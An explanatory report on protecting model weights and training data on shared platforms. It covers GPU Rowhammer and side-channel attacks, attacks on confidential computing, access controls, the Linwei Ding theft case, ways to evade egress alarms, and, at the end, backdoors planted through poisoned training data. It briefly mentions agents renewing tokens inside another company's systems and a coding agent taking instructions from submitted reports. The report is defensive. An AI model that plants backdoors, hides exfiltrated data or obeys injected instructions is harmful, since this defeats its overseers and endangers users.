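By July 2025, Wiz had used similar container escapes to reach sensitive customer data at Replicate, which runs AI models for its customers, and at the cloud provider DigitalOcean. It had also published research on isolation at Hugging Face and SAP. These findings don't show how well these services separate their customers today.

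Isolation can also fail inside one customer's project while holding between customers. Palo Alto Networks' *ModeLeak* describes two examples that the company's Unit 42 team found in Google's Vertex AI.

The first flaw was in custom training jobs. Google ran these jobs in a separate area, but under a service account that by default could read and write all the storage in the customer's project. Someone allowed only to create training jobs could therefore read datasets that their own account couldn't open.

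For the second, the researchers altered a model so that it would give them remote control of the machine that ran it, then deployed it in their own test project. The model's service account could only read files, but it could read those of every other model deployed in the project, including models that other teams had deployed. The researchers copied all of these files.

They also copied adapters, the small sets of extra weights that some kinds of fine-tuning produce. Google's console didn't let users export these fine-tuned language models. If the pump company had fine-tuned its public model this way, a thief would only need to steal the adapter.

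Google has fixed both flaws. Palo Alto Networks recommends keeping test projects separate from live ones and letting very few people deploy models in a project that contains sensitive ones. That seems right even on platforms without these flaws, because a team that tests a stranger's model next to its own relies entirely on the platform's internal permissions.

### Virtual machines

Each virtual machine has its own kernel. An intruder who becomes root inside one virtual machine still has to find a flaw in the hypervisor, or in something else that connects the machine to the host, before they can reach another one. The hypervisor exposes far fewer functions to attack than a full kernel.

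A virtual machine takes longer to start than a container and needs memory for its own operating system. For GPU jobs, the bigger drawback is that platforms usually give each virtual machine a whole GPU to keep users separate.

Two virtual machines with their own GPUs may still share main memory, and one may slow the other down enough for the second machine's user to measure. This creates a side channel, a way to infer what a neighbour is doing from effects such as delays. *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem* (2026) concerns a channel of this kind between separate GPUs.

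### Several tenants on one GPU

Operators can share a GPU through time-sharing, where jobs take turns on it. They can also partition some data-centre GPUs. NVIDIA's Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) divides one GPU into parts, each with its own processing units and memory. Partitioning is meant to provide stronger isolation because the hardware enforces the separation.

With either method, a job can leave data in memory when it finishes, and the next job may be able to read it. The LeftoverLocals flaw of 2024 was an example. *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) cites research that recovered images and the outputs of machine-learning models from such data. Clearing the memory between jobs prevents this, but it doesn't protect against another user's job running at the same time.

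Partitions can leak too. *PAGE404* (Nazaraliyev, Zhang and Abu-Ghazaleh, 2026) studied NVIDIA's GH200, which combines a CPU and a GPU in one module. The GH200 counts how often the GPU reads each region of main memory. By default, the driver moves a region's data into the GPU's own faster memory after 256 reads.

The researchers found that all the partitions share one limited pool of these counters. When a program in one partition read from about 360 to 380 different pages of memory, it used up the pool and pushed out a counter that belonged to another partition. A program in that other partition could then detect, by timing its reads, that its data hadn't moved when it should have.

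Two cooperating programs in different partitions could use this effect to send each other about 8,500 bits a second, with an error rate of 1.5%. At that rate, sending the pump model's 140 gigabytes would take more than four years, but sending a 256-bit encryption key would take a thirtieth of a second. The attacker must already have a program running in the victim's partition.

A spy with only an ordinary container on another partition of the same GPU can also learn about a neighbour's work without inside help. The researchers used a related effect, in which one tenant's work delays the driver's response to another, to identify which language model a neighbour was running with roughly 90% accuracy. They could also estimate the length of the text the model was processing to within about five tokens (words or pieces of words) on average.

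NVIDIA told Nazaraliyev and colleagues that it doesn't consider this a security issue, because the leak is coarse and untrusted tenants don't share NVLink, the fast connection between chips. The researchers reply that their attack doesn't require shared NVLink. NVIDIA is right that the leak is coarse, since nobody recovered a prompt or any weights from another tenant. But the result shows that partitions share more than customers would expect, and on the GH200 a partition inside a container is the strongest separation available between tenants of one GPU.

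### Flipping bits in a neighbour's memory

Some attackers can change another user's data without permission to write to it. Memory chips store each bit as an electric charge in a cell, and the cells are arranged in closely packed rows. When a program reads certain rows extremely often, charge can leak from the rows next to them until a bit flips from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0. This attack is called Rowhammer, and researchers have studied it on ordinary computer memory for more than a decade.

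*GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) showed that Rowhammer also works on discrete graphics cards. The attack produced eight bit flips across four memory banks of an NVIDIA A6000, a workstation GPU that some cloud providers rent out. With a single flip, it reduced the accuracy of five image-recognition models by 56% to 80%.

Changing one bit can do so much damage because of how computers store weights. A common 16-bit format stores part of each number as an exponent, much like scientific notation. Changing the exponent's highest bit from 0 to 1 makes the weight 2¹⁶, or 65,536, times larger. A weight of 0.01 becomes about 655, which can be far larger than everything else in the calculation.

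The attacker needed to run jobs on the same time-shared GPU as the victim, and the GPU's error-correcting code (ECC) had to be off. ECC stores extra bits alongside the data so that the GPU can repair small errors. It slows these GPUs by up to 10% and reduces their usable memory by about 6%, so some operators do without it. The Toronto group found two cloud providers that left it off by default.

The group's next attack, *GPUBreach* (Lin, Yan and colleagues, 2026), gave much more control. It flipped bits in the GPU's page tables, which determine the parts of memory each program may use. An ordinary program could then read and change all the memory on the GPU. The researchers used this to copy another program's encryption keys and a language model's weights. They also changed a single instruction in a shared software library, which cut models' accuracy from as much as 80% to zero without changing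 the models' weights.

The attack also gained root access to the host from the GPU. It still required ECC to be off, but it worked even when the IOMMU, a hardware feature that restricts which parts of main memory a device can reach, was turned on. This makes the attack a threat even when only one customer uses the machine, because any program with access to the GPU could take over the whole computer.

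Turning on ECC, as NVIDIA had recommended, stopped both of these attacks. In August 2026 the group published a third, *GPUThor*, which works even with ECC on. The earlier attacks read the rows next to their target and the decoy rows, which are meant to divert the memory's built-in protection, equally often. *GPUThor* reads the rows next to its target far more often than the decoys, which produces thousands of times as many bit flips.

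| Attack | Flips per gigabyte on an A6000, ECC off | Most serious result shown | ECC during that result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer (2025) | 16 | Ruined accuracy of image models | Off |
| GPUBreach (2026) | 45 | Root on the host | Off |
| GPUThor (2026) | 114,488 | Root on the host | On |

NVIDIA's ECC can repair one flipped bit in each block of 16 bytes and detect two. Three flips can make it change the wrong bit without reporting a serious error. On the A6000 with ECC on, Lin and colleagues caused 94 errors that the GPU could detect but not repair, and one that it repaired wrongly.

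The detected errors are enough to disrupt other people's work. Each one stops every job on the GPU until someone resets it. If an attacker needs about 1.02 hours to cause an error and the operator needs 0.3 hours to recover, the machine is down for

0.3 / (1.02 + 0.3) ≈ 23%

of the time. For the pump company, this could mean losing the work since its last checkpoint about once an hour.

With ECC enabled, gaining root access took four days of preparation and then less than two minutes. If the IOMMU is also enabled, the attacker needs one of the rare errors that ECC repairs wrongly. If the IOMMU is disabled, the more common detected errors also work, because the GPU keeps running for about ten milliseconds after detecting one. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* reports that this takeover works with ECC enabled on all four GPU models tested,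 but the researchers demonstrated it only on the A6000. They couldn't enable ECC on the other three, which they had rented.

The attack caused no bit flips on the tested GPUs that use high-bandwidth memory, the type found in the A100, H100 and other GPUs that companies buy to train large models. The pump company's main training run is therefore probably safe from this attack, but its smaller test jobs might not be if the operator runs them on cheaper workstation GPUs. The researchers warn that the A100 has the same basic kind of ECC, so a future method that caused triple flips on an A100 could get past its ECC.

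No software update can fully fix the problem. OSG (2026), a consortium that pools research computing, passes on NVIDIA's advice to use ECC together with the IOMMU, watch for unusual numbers of memory errors and review who shares GPUs. It tells its members to start with shared machines where users can run any code.

### Protecting data from the operator

Virtual machines don't protect customers from the operator, because an administrator who controls the hypervisor can normally read the memory of every virtual machine on it. Confidential computing is meant to prevent this by having the processor encrypt a virtual machine's memory with keys that the operator's software never gets. The processor also detects attempts by that software to alter the memory. On recent NVIDIA GPUs, the protection extends to data on the GPU and to the connections between chips.

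The customer also needs to know that the machine really has this protection, and that nobody has swapped the software inside it. Attestation provides the evidence:

1. As the virtual machine starts, the hardware computes a digest of the software it loads.
2. The processor signs a report containing that digest, using a key that traces back to the manufacturer. The GPU produces a signed report of its own.
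3. The customer checks the signatures and compares the digest with the expected one.
4. If everything matches, the customer sends the key that decrypts the weights or data.

Attestation proves which software started, but it can't show that the software is harmless. If the pump company loaded a model with a backdoor into a confidential virtual machine, every check would pass. The doctoral student's evaluation code would also keep its access to the training data, because both are inside the protected area.

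How much protection slows a model depends heavily on the hardware and settings. Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, ran two language models on one H100 with and without protection. Without it, the GPU produced 18% more text per second with the smaller model and 21% more with the larger one. The first word took 22% to 28% longer to appear when protection was on. The researchers suggest reserving 15% to 25% extra capacity.

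Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, measured much lower costs on the newer B200. Both work at Confidential.ai, which may have an interest in a low figure, but they also report the unfavourable results:

| Work on B200 GPUs | Loss of speed |
|---|---|
| Running a model, well configured | About 1–3% |
| Running a model, standard software settings | 30–40% |
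| Training on eight GPUs | 10–13% |

Calculations run at almost full speed. The delays come from encrypting traffic, which adds about 12 millionths of a second to every command sent to the GPU. In a test program that sent 181 separate commands for each step, a step took 2.4 times as long with protection. When Asad and Grunseid bundled the commands into one, it took only 4% longer. Training slows down more because the GPUs constantly exchange results, and all of that traffic needs encrypting. At those rates, a ten-day training run would take a little over eleven days. That delay seems reasonable if the weights are valuable and the operator is a stranger.

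### Attacks on confidential computing

Isolation protects less against someone with physical access to the hardware. In 2025 researchers published three attacks, WireTap, Battering RAM and TEE.fail, that use an interposer, a small circuit board placed between a memory module and its slot. The first two worked on servers with an older type of memory, DDR4, according to Intel (2025). TEE.fail extended the method to the newer DDR5.

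In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) built the equipment for their attack from second-hand parts for less than $1,000, whereas earlier work had put the cost at around $170,000. The attack exploits a shortcut in the encryption, which makes the same data at the same address always look the same when encrypted. By watching the encrypted traffic, the researchers could build a dictionary of recurring values and use it to work out secrets, including an Intel processor's attestation key.

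They took that key from a fully updated Intel machine and could use it to sign false reports for any machine. They also passed off an NVIDIA attestation from a different computer as their own, which let them run GPU jobs without protection while the customer's checks still succeeded.

Intel has told the researchers that it can't fix the encryption on existing processors with an update. An older Intel design for personal computers resisted such attacks by varying the encryption with every write, but *TEE Anchor* (2026) notes that Intel discontinued it, partly because it was slow. Neither Intel nor AMD promises that its products will stop physical attacks, and AMD states in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it plans no countermeasures.

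Their position is consistent, but it leaves customers with a gap in protection. Many people buy confidential computing because they don't trust the operator, yet the operator's staff can open the server. Some customers now check that a processor is in a known data centre, or accept only processors on an approved list. Both measures help, but they require trusting whoever guards the building.

An attacker may not need to open the server. In *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, Shen and Qin (2026) used only software to extract the secret from which AMD's EPYC Milan processors derive their attestation keys. The attacker needs full control of the host and the ability to replace its firmware (the built-in software that starts the machine), both of which a dishonest administrator could have.

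The attacker can then forge a report for any firmware version, so a report that shows the latest update doesn't prove that the machine has it. The attack applies to Milan, the first generation of AMD processors with this form of protection. A customer worried about the operator's administrators should not send keys to machines with those processors.

### What stronger separation costs

Separate accounts and folders are enough for colleagues who trust each other and mainly need protection from mistakes. Containers make it easier to run different software side by side, but an operator shouldn't rely on them to stop a stranger with a rented account or a malicious file. To protect against either, the pump company should ask for virtual machines with whole GPUs. If it has to share a GPU, a partition is better than time-sharing.

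Confidential computing on recent processors is worth having as protection against an administrator who works remotely. To protect itself against a state, or anyone else who can get into the server room, the company would need its own hardware in a building it controls, and it would then have to trust its own staff.

Giving each team whole GPUs removes much of the saving that leads teams to share a platform. Four teams that each need a GPU for a fifth of the day could share one, but with separate GPUs they would pay for four, each idle 80% of the time. The Next Web observes that giving every tenant a separate card conflicts with the business of companies that sell shared GPU time by the hour. Customers who want this separation will therefore probably have to ask for it and pay extra.

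Strong separation also makes collaboration harder. If the university group moved to its own machines, someone would have to send it a 140-gigabyte copy of every checkpoint it wanted to test, and each copy would need protecting. The student and the professor would no longer be able to see training runs in progress.

The company could instead keep the project on one platform and separate only the riskiest jobs. The student's evaluation code could run in its own virtual machine, under a service account that can read the checkpoint and the test questions but not the service records. The university could then keep testing every checkpoint, and someone who stole the student's password could no longer use the evaluation code to read ten years of customer data.

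## Which access controls keep model weights and training data from being stolen?

A virtual machine can keep outsiders away from the pump company's checkpoints, but the training engineer and the service account that writes the checkpoints need access to them. To protect files from people and programs with legitimate access, a platform needs rules about who may do what, for how long and with whose approval. It also needs a limit on what data can leave the platform, in case the rules fail.

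### Permissions that match the work

Under role-based access, an administrator gives permissions to a role, such as "release manager", and then assigns people to it. When the release manager leaves, the administrator removes one assignment instead of dozens of separate permissions. Roles tend to gain permissions over time, though, because adding one solves an immediate problem and nobody complains about having too many. Least privilege is the rule that each identity gets only the permissions its task requires. The pump project's service account, which runs every kind of job, breaks this rule.

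Short-lived credentials limit how long a leak is dangerous. A program proves its identity, receives a token that works for perhaps an hour, and then has to request another. If someone leaves such a token in a notebook, it will probably have expired by the time a thief finds it. Expiry gives much less protection against an intruder who is still on the machine and can request a new token, as OpenAI's agents did inside Hugging Face.

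The platform can require a second person to approve a few actions. The approver has to understand the request. A colleague can judge "copy checkpoint 12 to the university's storage" but will probably approve "grant storage role B" without evaluating it. The rule also has to cover changes to permissions, or an administrator could get around it by granting themselves a role that needs no approval.

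OpenAI described how it controls access to model weights in a June 2024 account of its research infrastructure. Staff need approval from several people to access storage that holds the weights, and the access expires unless they renew it. A language model suggests the narrowest role that would meet the request, which helps because people who don't know which permission they need tend to ask for a broad one.

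Reviewers make mistakes, especially when they see many requests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) gives an example from the review of training environments, the simulated tasks on which a model practises. Automated monitors flagged faulty environments, but human reviewers sometimes dismissed the warnings as false alarms, and some of these environments stayed in use longer than they should have.

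### Using weights without a copy of them

Most people who work with a model don't need a copy of its weights. A doctoral student may need only the model's answers to test questions, and a release manager only its scores. They can use a weight-access interface, a service that holds the weights, runs the work a researcher requests and returns only the result. In a 2024 report, RAND recommended strengthening these interfaces against theft and reducing the number of people who can reach the weights any other way.

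How well an interface protects model weights depends on what it lets researchers do. Text answers reveal little about individual weights. Researchers who study how a model works may need its internal calculations, which reveal more. Letting researchers run their own code beside the weights is riskiest, because that code could read the weights and hide them in its output. The pump company could cap each evaluation run's output at one megabyte, which is enough for scores but would mean that copying 140 gigabytes of weights took 140,000 runs.

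A public interface can leak some of a model's weights. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Carlini, Paleka and colleagues recovered the complete final layer of two older OpenAI models for less than $20, though one layer is only a small part of a model. They used information from the interface about each word's probability. OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces in response. A customer can also train an imitation on a model's answers, and permissions on the weights don't prevent that.

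An intruder on a server that runs a model might disguise stolen weights as ordinary answers. In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, Anthropic describes a prototype that checks whether outputs come from a specific set of weights. The company also now signs all its internal text-token traffic, which has helped it catch one rare, harmless fault. Checks like these should make it harder to hide data among the answers, though Anthropic hasn't published a measurement of how much could still get through.

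### The pump project's new permissions

The company can now replace its single service account with separate accounts for training, evaluation and the coding agent's tests. The agent also gets its own identity, with a new token for each task.

| Identity | May do alone | Needs another person's approval |
|---|---|---|
| Data engineer | Read masked service records and fault reports, draft changes to training data | Add changes to the training set, see customers' names |
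| Training engineer | Read the tracker and samples of training data, draft training code | Start a full run with changed code, copy a checkpoint out |
| Release manager | Read the tracker, scores and registry | Publish a model version |
| Doctoral student | Read and annotate selected parts of fault reports, edit evaluation code, see scores | Add annotations to the training set |
| Professor | Read selected parts of fault reports, see scores | Add a university member |
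| Platform administrator | See machine health and the job queue | Enter the project's workspace, for two hours at most |
| Training account | Read the training set, package mirror and original weights, write checkpoints and tracker entries | Run anything except approved training code |
| Evaluation account | Read one checkpoint and the test questions, return up to 1 MB of scores | Anything else |
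| AI coding agent | Read project code and logs of its own tests, draft code changes, start test jobs | Add its changes to the project's code |
| Agent's test account | Read made-up fault reports, write to one empty folder | Anything else |

Someone who steals the student's password can no longer use the evaluation code to read the service records. The coding agent now sees logs only from tests on made-up reports, so a stranger can't pass it instructions by submitting a real report. The agent also can't delete old checkpoints to free up disk space.

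The training engineer still writes code that runs with access to the training data and the weights. A second engineer reviews it, but a few lines that copy data to the wrong place are easy to miss in a long change, so the company should also block training jobs from reaching the internet. The platform administrator may still be able to bypass all these rules, which is one reason to use confidential computing as well.

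### How long does it take to copy a model?

A limit on egress makes use of the fact that weights are large. The time a transfer takes, in seconds, is

*t* = 8 × *P* × *b* / *R*

where *P* is the number of parameters, *b* is the number of bytes for each one and *R* is the speed of the connection in bits per second. The 8 converts bytes to bits.

| What the thief copies | Size | At 1 Gbit/s | At 10 Mbit/s | At 100 kbit/s |
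|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion parameters, 2 bytes each | 140 GB | 19 minutes | 31 hours | 130 days |
| The same model at 4 bits per parameter | 35 GB | 5 minutes | 8 hours | 32 days |
| Only its difference from the public model, at 1 bit per parameter | 8.75 GB | 70 seconds | 2 hours | 8 days |
| One trillion parameters, 2 bytes each | 2 TB | 4.4 hours | 18.5 days | 5 years |

Copying a 70-billion-parameter model at 10 Mbit/s takes 31 hours, so a thief who starts on Friday evening has all of it before Monday. Hugging Face's staff missed an attack over a weekend in July, so 31 hours may not be enough time to detect the theft and stop it.

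Compression makes model weights easier to steal because it leaves a thief with less data to send out. People routinely store models at four bits per parameter so that they fit on cheaper hardware, usually with a small loss of quality, and a thief can compress stolen weights the same way.

The third row matters most for the pump company, which started from a public model. *BitDelta* (2024), by Liu, Xiao and colleagues, showed that the changes from fine-tuning can be stored in one bit per parameter with little loss of performance, even for a 70-billion-parameter model. A thief who has the public model then needs to copy only those changes, which takes two hours instead of 31. The same limit gives more protection to a developer that trained its model from scratch, because a thief has no public version to start from.

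A thief can also split a transfer across several accounts. If the platform allows each account 10 Mbit/s, ten accounts together can copy the full 140 gigabytes in about three hours. The limit therefore has to apply to the combined traffic crossing the platform's boundary.

Slow transfers get around alarms in a similar way. If an alarm goes off when an account sends more than 5 gigabytes in a day, a thief can send 4.9 gigabytes a day and have the compressed 35-gigabyte model after eight days without triggering it. Adding up each account's transfers over a month would reveal this, unless the thief switches accounts.

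The company can set a much lower limit if it first works out how much data has to leave. If mechanics ask 20,000 questions a day and the average answer is 2 kilobytes, the answers total 40 megabytes a day, so a daily limit of 100 megabytes leaves plenty of room. At that rate, copying the full model would take almost four years. Copying only the fine-tuning changes would take about three months, so someone would still have to notice the theft within that time.

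Large transfers that the project needs, such as backups, can use a separate route that two people must approve. Companies that train the most capable models already use controls like these. Anthropic announced in May 2025 that it had introduced early bandwidth limits around its model weights. It has since set its computing clusters to block all outbound traffic by default, so each permitted connection needs an explicit exception.

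### Why training data needs different protection

The company can deny nearly everyone access to the model's 70 billion weights, because nobody learns anything by reading them. But some people do need to read the training data. The data engineer has to read the reports to find one that blames the wrong bearing, and the university group has to see the text it annotates.

The training data is also much smaller than the weights. If the project has 100,000 fault reports of 2 kilobytes each, they total 200 megabytes and could be copied off the platform in under three minutes at 10 Mbit/s. Someone with read access could also photograph the most interesting reports on a screen. Limits on outgoing data therefore help little, and the company has to control which parts of the data each person can see.

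A database can restrict access by record, so that a mechanic in one region sees only that region's reports. It can also restrict access by column, so that the university group sees the pump model, symptoms and diagnosis it needs, but not the customer's name or the site's location. Masking replaces sensitive values with substitutes. If the same utility always becomes "Customer 417", the group can still see that one site has had six failures without knowing whose it is.

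Free text can still contain identifying details after columns are masked. A mechanic may have written that the fault occurred "at the island station next to the ferry", which identifies the site to anyone local. Automatic tools miss some of these details, so a person should check a sample before the university gets access. Masking should also happen before training, because language models can memorise parts of their training data and repeat them.

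Logs help protect the data that people can still read. A useful log shows who opened which records, when and from which program. The data engineer might normally read a few hundred reports a day, so reading all 100,000 in an hour would justify a phone call to check. After a theft, the company can also use the log to work out which customers to warn. An intruder who can edit the log can remove the evidence, so the log should be stored on a system that project members can't change.

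In May 2025 the US National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI published guidance called *AI Data Security* with agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the UK. It advises organisations to classify data by sensitivity, set access accordingly, encrypt it and delete it securely when they no longer need it. It also recommends privacy protections such as data masking and federated learning, in which each organisation trains on its own data and shares only the resulting changes to the model. The agencies caution that some of these methods may need too much computing power to be practical.

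They also advise treating an AI system's output as generally having the same sensitivity as its input. For the pump project, this means that if the service records are confidential, the fine-tuned weights and the model's answers should be too. A mechanic who isn't allowed to see another utility's records shouldn't be able to get them by asking the model.

### What did Linwei Ding take from Google?

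In the best-documented insider theft from an AI developer, Linwei Ding had permission to read what he took. He joined Google as a software engineer in 2019 and worked on software for the GPUs in its data centres. According to the Justice Department's *Indictment* (2024), his job gave him access to confidential information about the hardware, the software that ran it and the models that used it.

From May 2022 to May 2023, Ding copied text from Google's files into the Notes application on his company laptop. He turned the notes into PDF files and uploaded them to a personal account on Google's cloud service. The first indictment covered more than 500 files, and new charges in February 2025 covered more than 1,000. The trial evidence ran to more than 2,000 pages, according to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. Those pages described Google's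 AI chips, its networking hardware and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer. The charges didn't concern model weights.

Google had many of the controls that security guides recommend. It monitored and logged certain data transfers, checked every device that joined its network and limited the most sensitive documents to staff whose work involved them. It also compared where employees logged in with where they used their badges to enter doors. Prosecutors say copying through Notes helped Ding avoid immediate detection. The Wire China reports that he had kept extensive notes in the same application since his first day, so a large collection of work notes would hardly have looked unusual.

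A control that compares two records can fail if either record is unreliable. Another employee helped defeat the badge check by scanning Ding's badge at the entrance while he was in China, so that Ding appeared to be working in his US office.

Google first noticed an upload by Ding on 2 December 2023 or soon after, when he uploaded more files to a second personal account. He told an investigator on 8 December that he had wanted evidence of his work and had no plans to leave. He signed a statement that he had deleted everything. He resigned on 26 December, and three days later Google learned that he had appeared at an investor conference in Beijing as the chief executive of his own start-up. The indictment suggests that Google searched his network history only then, and found the year of earlier uploads.

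The Justice Department says that Ding downloaded the files to his own computer less than two weeks before he resigned, which falls within the three weeks between his interview and that search. If Google had searched its existing logs on 8 December, it could have found the uploads while the files were still in an account on its own service.

A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports that Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage convictions in August. He found too little evidence that Ding knew or intended that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government. The seven theft convictions stand. On 1 September, Chhabria sentenced Ding to a year minus a day in prison, two years of supervised release and almost $190,000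 in restitution (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*).

Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. In October the US government sanctioned five Chinese entities linked to him (Hess, 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*). His lawyer told the jury that Ding "never used them, he never transferred them, he never tried to sell them" (Bloomberg Government, 2026, *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent*).

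Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* quotes the ruling's description of Ding's theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", yet he went undetected for about a year and a half. A more careful insider might never have been detected, though one case can't show how often this happens.

Narrower permissions might have reduced what Ding could read, but he needed much of it for his job. An egress limit designed for model weights would not have stopped him, since 1,000 one-megabyte files take only 13 minutes to send at 10 Mbit/s. Blocking uploads from work laptops to personal cloud accounts would have made this method harder. The easiest improvement would have been to check the previous two years of his activity after the first suspicious upload.

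### What the leading companies promise

The most recent published detail comes from Anthropic, which began a company-wide security effort in April 2026, partly because its Mythos model had become an attractive target for well-funded attackers. Anthropic says it has since reduced the number of people and programs with standing access to systems that hold weights or customer data. Its internal services must now verify each other's identity before they communicate, and it has retired some shared internal services.

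Anthropic aims to have central records of all its critical AI development by January 2027, with AI checking them for suspicious behaviour by staff and AI systems. It wants to complete "a strong majority" of a list of major security improvements by July 2027. It says its current protections should stop most attackers from stealing weights, but it doesn't guarantee how effective they are. The public version of its plan leaves out some details that could help attackers, which also makes it harder for outsiders to judge the company's progress.

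In November 2026, Anthropic postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks to improve the model's alignment and the security of model weights. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that no specific incident had prompted the decision (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*).

Anthropic is also moving more than 100 technical employees to safety and security projects (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*). Smaller research projects continue, and Amodei expects them to make up some of the lost time. Anthropic decides what counts as satisfactory progress, and Amodei says the company could extend the delay "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January" (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest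 frontier model to address security*).

OpenAI and Google DeepMind base their security requirements on what a model can do. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires stronger security for models with "High" capability in areas such as cyberattacks or biological weapons. If a model reaches the "Critical" level, OpenAI promises to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards and security.

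The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses RAND's security levels. It recommends roughly level 2 for models that could give serious help with cyberattacks or weapons, level 3 for those that could greatly accelerate AI research, and level 4 for those that could automate that research. The company argues that such measures do much less good if only some developers adopt them, because an attacker could steal a similar model from another developer.

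Google DeepMind's promise is the easiest to compare with an outside standard, OpenAI's has the most drastic consequence if security falls behind, and Anthropic's has the clearest deadlines. But each company judges for itself when a model has reached a threshold, and each can revise its policy. Anthropic has moved deadlines before, including one for a project on extreme security that it postponed from May to September 2026 so that staff could work on more urgent improvements.

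### What the law requires

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies its main duties to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train the largest models. These companies must publish and follow a framework that explains, among other things, how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised transfer or modification by insiders and outsiders. The law doesn't set a minimum level of security, so a company could comply by following a modest plan.

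Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state. Theft of weights counts as such an incident only if it results in death or injury, so a company might not have to report under that provision that a foreign intelligence service had stolen its best model.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. As amended, it closely follows California's law and likewise requires developers to publish frameworks that cover the security of model weights. It gives developers 72 hours to report a critical incident, rather than the 15 days California allows.

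The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to protect the models and the hardware that holds them. A voluntary code of practice from July 2025, which Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed, gives companies one way to show that they comply.

Signatories agree to specify which attackers, including insiders, their security should stop. They also agree to keep an inventory of every device and place that holds unreleased weights, encrypt the weights in storage and transit, and review who has access at least every six months. They strengthen the interfaces to the weights, for example by limiting how fast data can leave. Signatories may substitute other measures that achieve the same aims. They report serious security breaches, including stolen weights, within five days of learning of them, even if no one is hurt.

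*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls for stronger US legislation that would include testing, audits and limits on the pace of development. One option would turn a company's promise to wait into a legal duty by blocking the training or release of models above certain capability thresholds unless safety and security improve to match.

The pump company is far too small for these rules to apply, so its protection depends on its contract with the platform operator. The contract should state who may enter the workspace, how soon the operator must report a breach and how much data may leave.

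### Do strict controls slow research down?

Researchers have good reason to worry that these rules will slow them down, because much of their work is trying something small, looking at the result and trying again. If five people each make four requests a day and wait 15 minutes for each approval, the team loses a combined five hours a day.

People also find ways around rules that get in the way. In *Users Are Not the Enemy* (1999), Adams and Sasse found that staff who had to manage several frequently changing passwords wrote them down or chose weak ones. On a training platform, someone might copy a dataset to a private folder to avoid asking for it again next week, creating a copy that no permissions list includes.

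Secrecy has similar drawbacks. The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that OpenAI had divided sensitive projects into closed groups, whose members could discuss the work only with each other. Some staff found this made their work harder, though OpenAI later gave people more selective access.

There is less evidence about how much the controls slow research. Anthropic temporarily moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work and paused most new features to fix many systems at once. Most teams had met their targets by early summer. That effort doesn't show how much slower researchers work under the new rules.

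Anthropic has built test versions of its main research systems under extreme security to measure how much productivity is lost, but it hasn't published a figure. In May 2026 it doubted that moving work to fully isolated networks would be practical within one or two years. By October it planned to run some models in isolated environments soon. Isolating those models first seems sensible, because running a finished model requires less outside contact than research does.

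Supporters of strict controls can reply that most such controls needn't involve waiting. A platform can issue an hourly token in less than a second, and researchers who use a model through an interface don't have to download 140 gigabytes first. The pump project could require human approval only for rare or damaging actions, such as copying a checkpoint out. Three such requests a week, each with a 15-minute wait, would add up to 45 minutes of waiting.

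That reply is convincing for a project with settled tasks but weaker for exploratory research, where nobody knows in advance which data or which part of a model will matter. An exploratory team needs broader access inside its workspace, and can compensate with a tighter limit on what leaves it.

In either case, the company should measure how long people wait and ask them what they do in the meantime. If the doctoral student has to wait two days to run a ten-minute test, the professor may well lend the student a password, and the logs will then record the student's activity under the professor's name.

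## How can someone with access plant hidden behaviour in a model?

An intruder who reaches the pump company's data, code or checkpoints might want to change the model rather than copy it. Researchers have demonstrated ways to do this at every stage of training, mostly on small models. The methods an attacker can use, and the places where evidence may remain, depend on what they can change.

| What the attacker changes | Who could do it in the pump project | Where evidence may remain |
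|---|---|---|
| Training text | Anyone whose documents the company collects | The documents themselves |
| Labels and ratings | The doctoral student, who annotates fault reports | The history of annotations |
| Order of the examples | The platform administrator, or whoever maintains the data-loading library | A record of the examples used at each step, if the job kept one |
| Training code | The training engineer, or whoever maintains a library it uses | The code's version history |
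| Saved weights | Anyone with the training account's storage key | Storage logs and file digests |
| An adapter or merged model | The stranger who published it | The downloaded file |

### Poisoned training text

Most language models learn in two phases. In pretraining they learn to predict the next token in a very large collection of text, and in post-training they learn to behave as assistants or agents. An attacker can plant a backdoor in either phase by adding examples that pair a trigger with the behaviour they want. The model learns this link as it learns any other pattern in the data. Because the rest of the data doesn't contain the trigger, it doesn't weaken the link or spread the bad behaviour to normal requests.

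Researchers usually measure a backdoor by its attack success rate:

attack success rate = triggered inputs that produce the attacker's behaviour / all triggered inputs tested

Researchers also check that the behaviour almost never appears without the trigger, since users would otherwise notice it. The measured rate of the behaviour depends heavily on how many tries each input gets, so two studies can report very different rates for equally strong backdoors.

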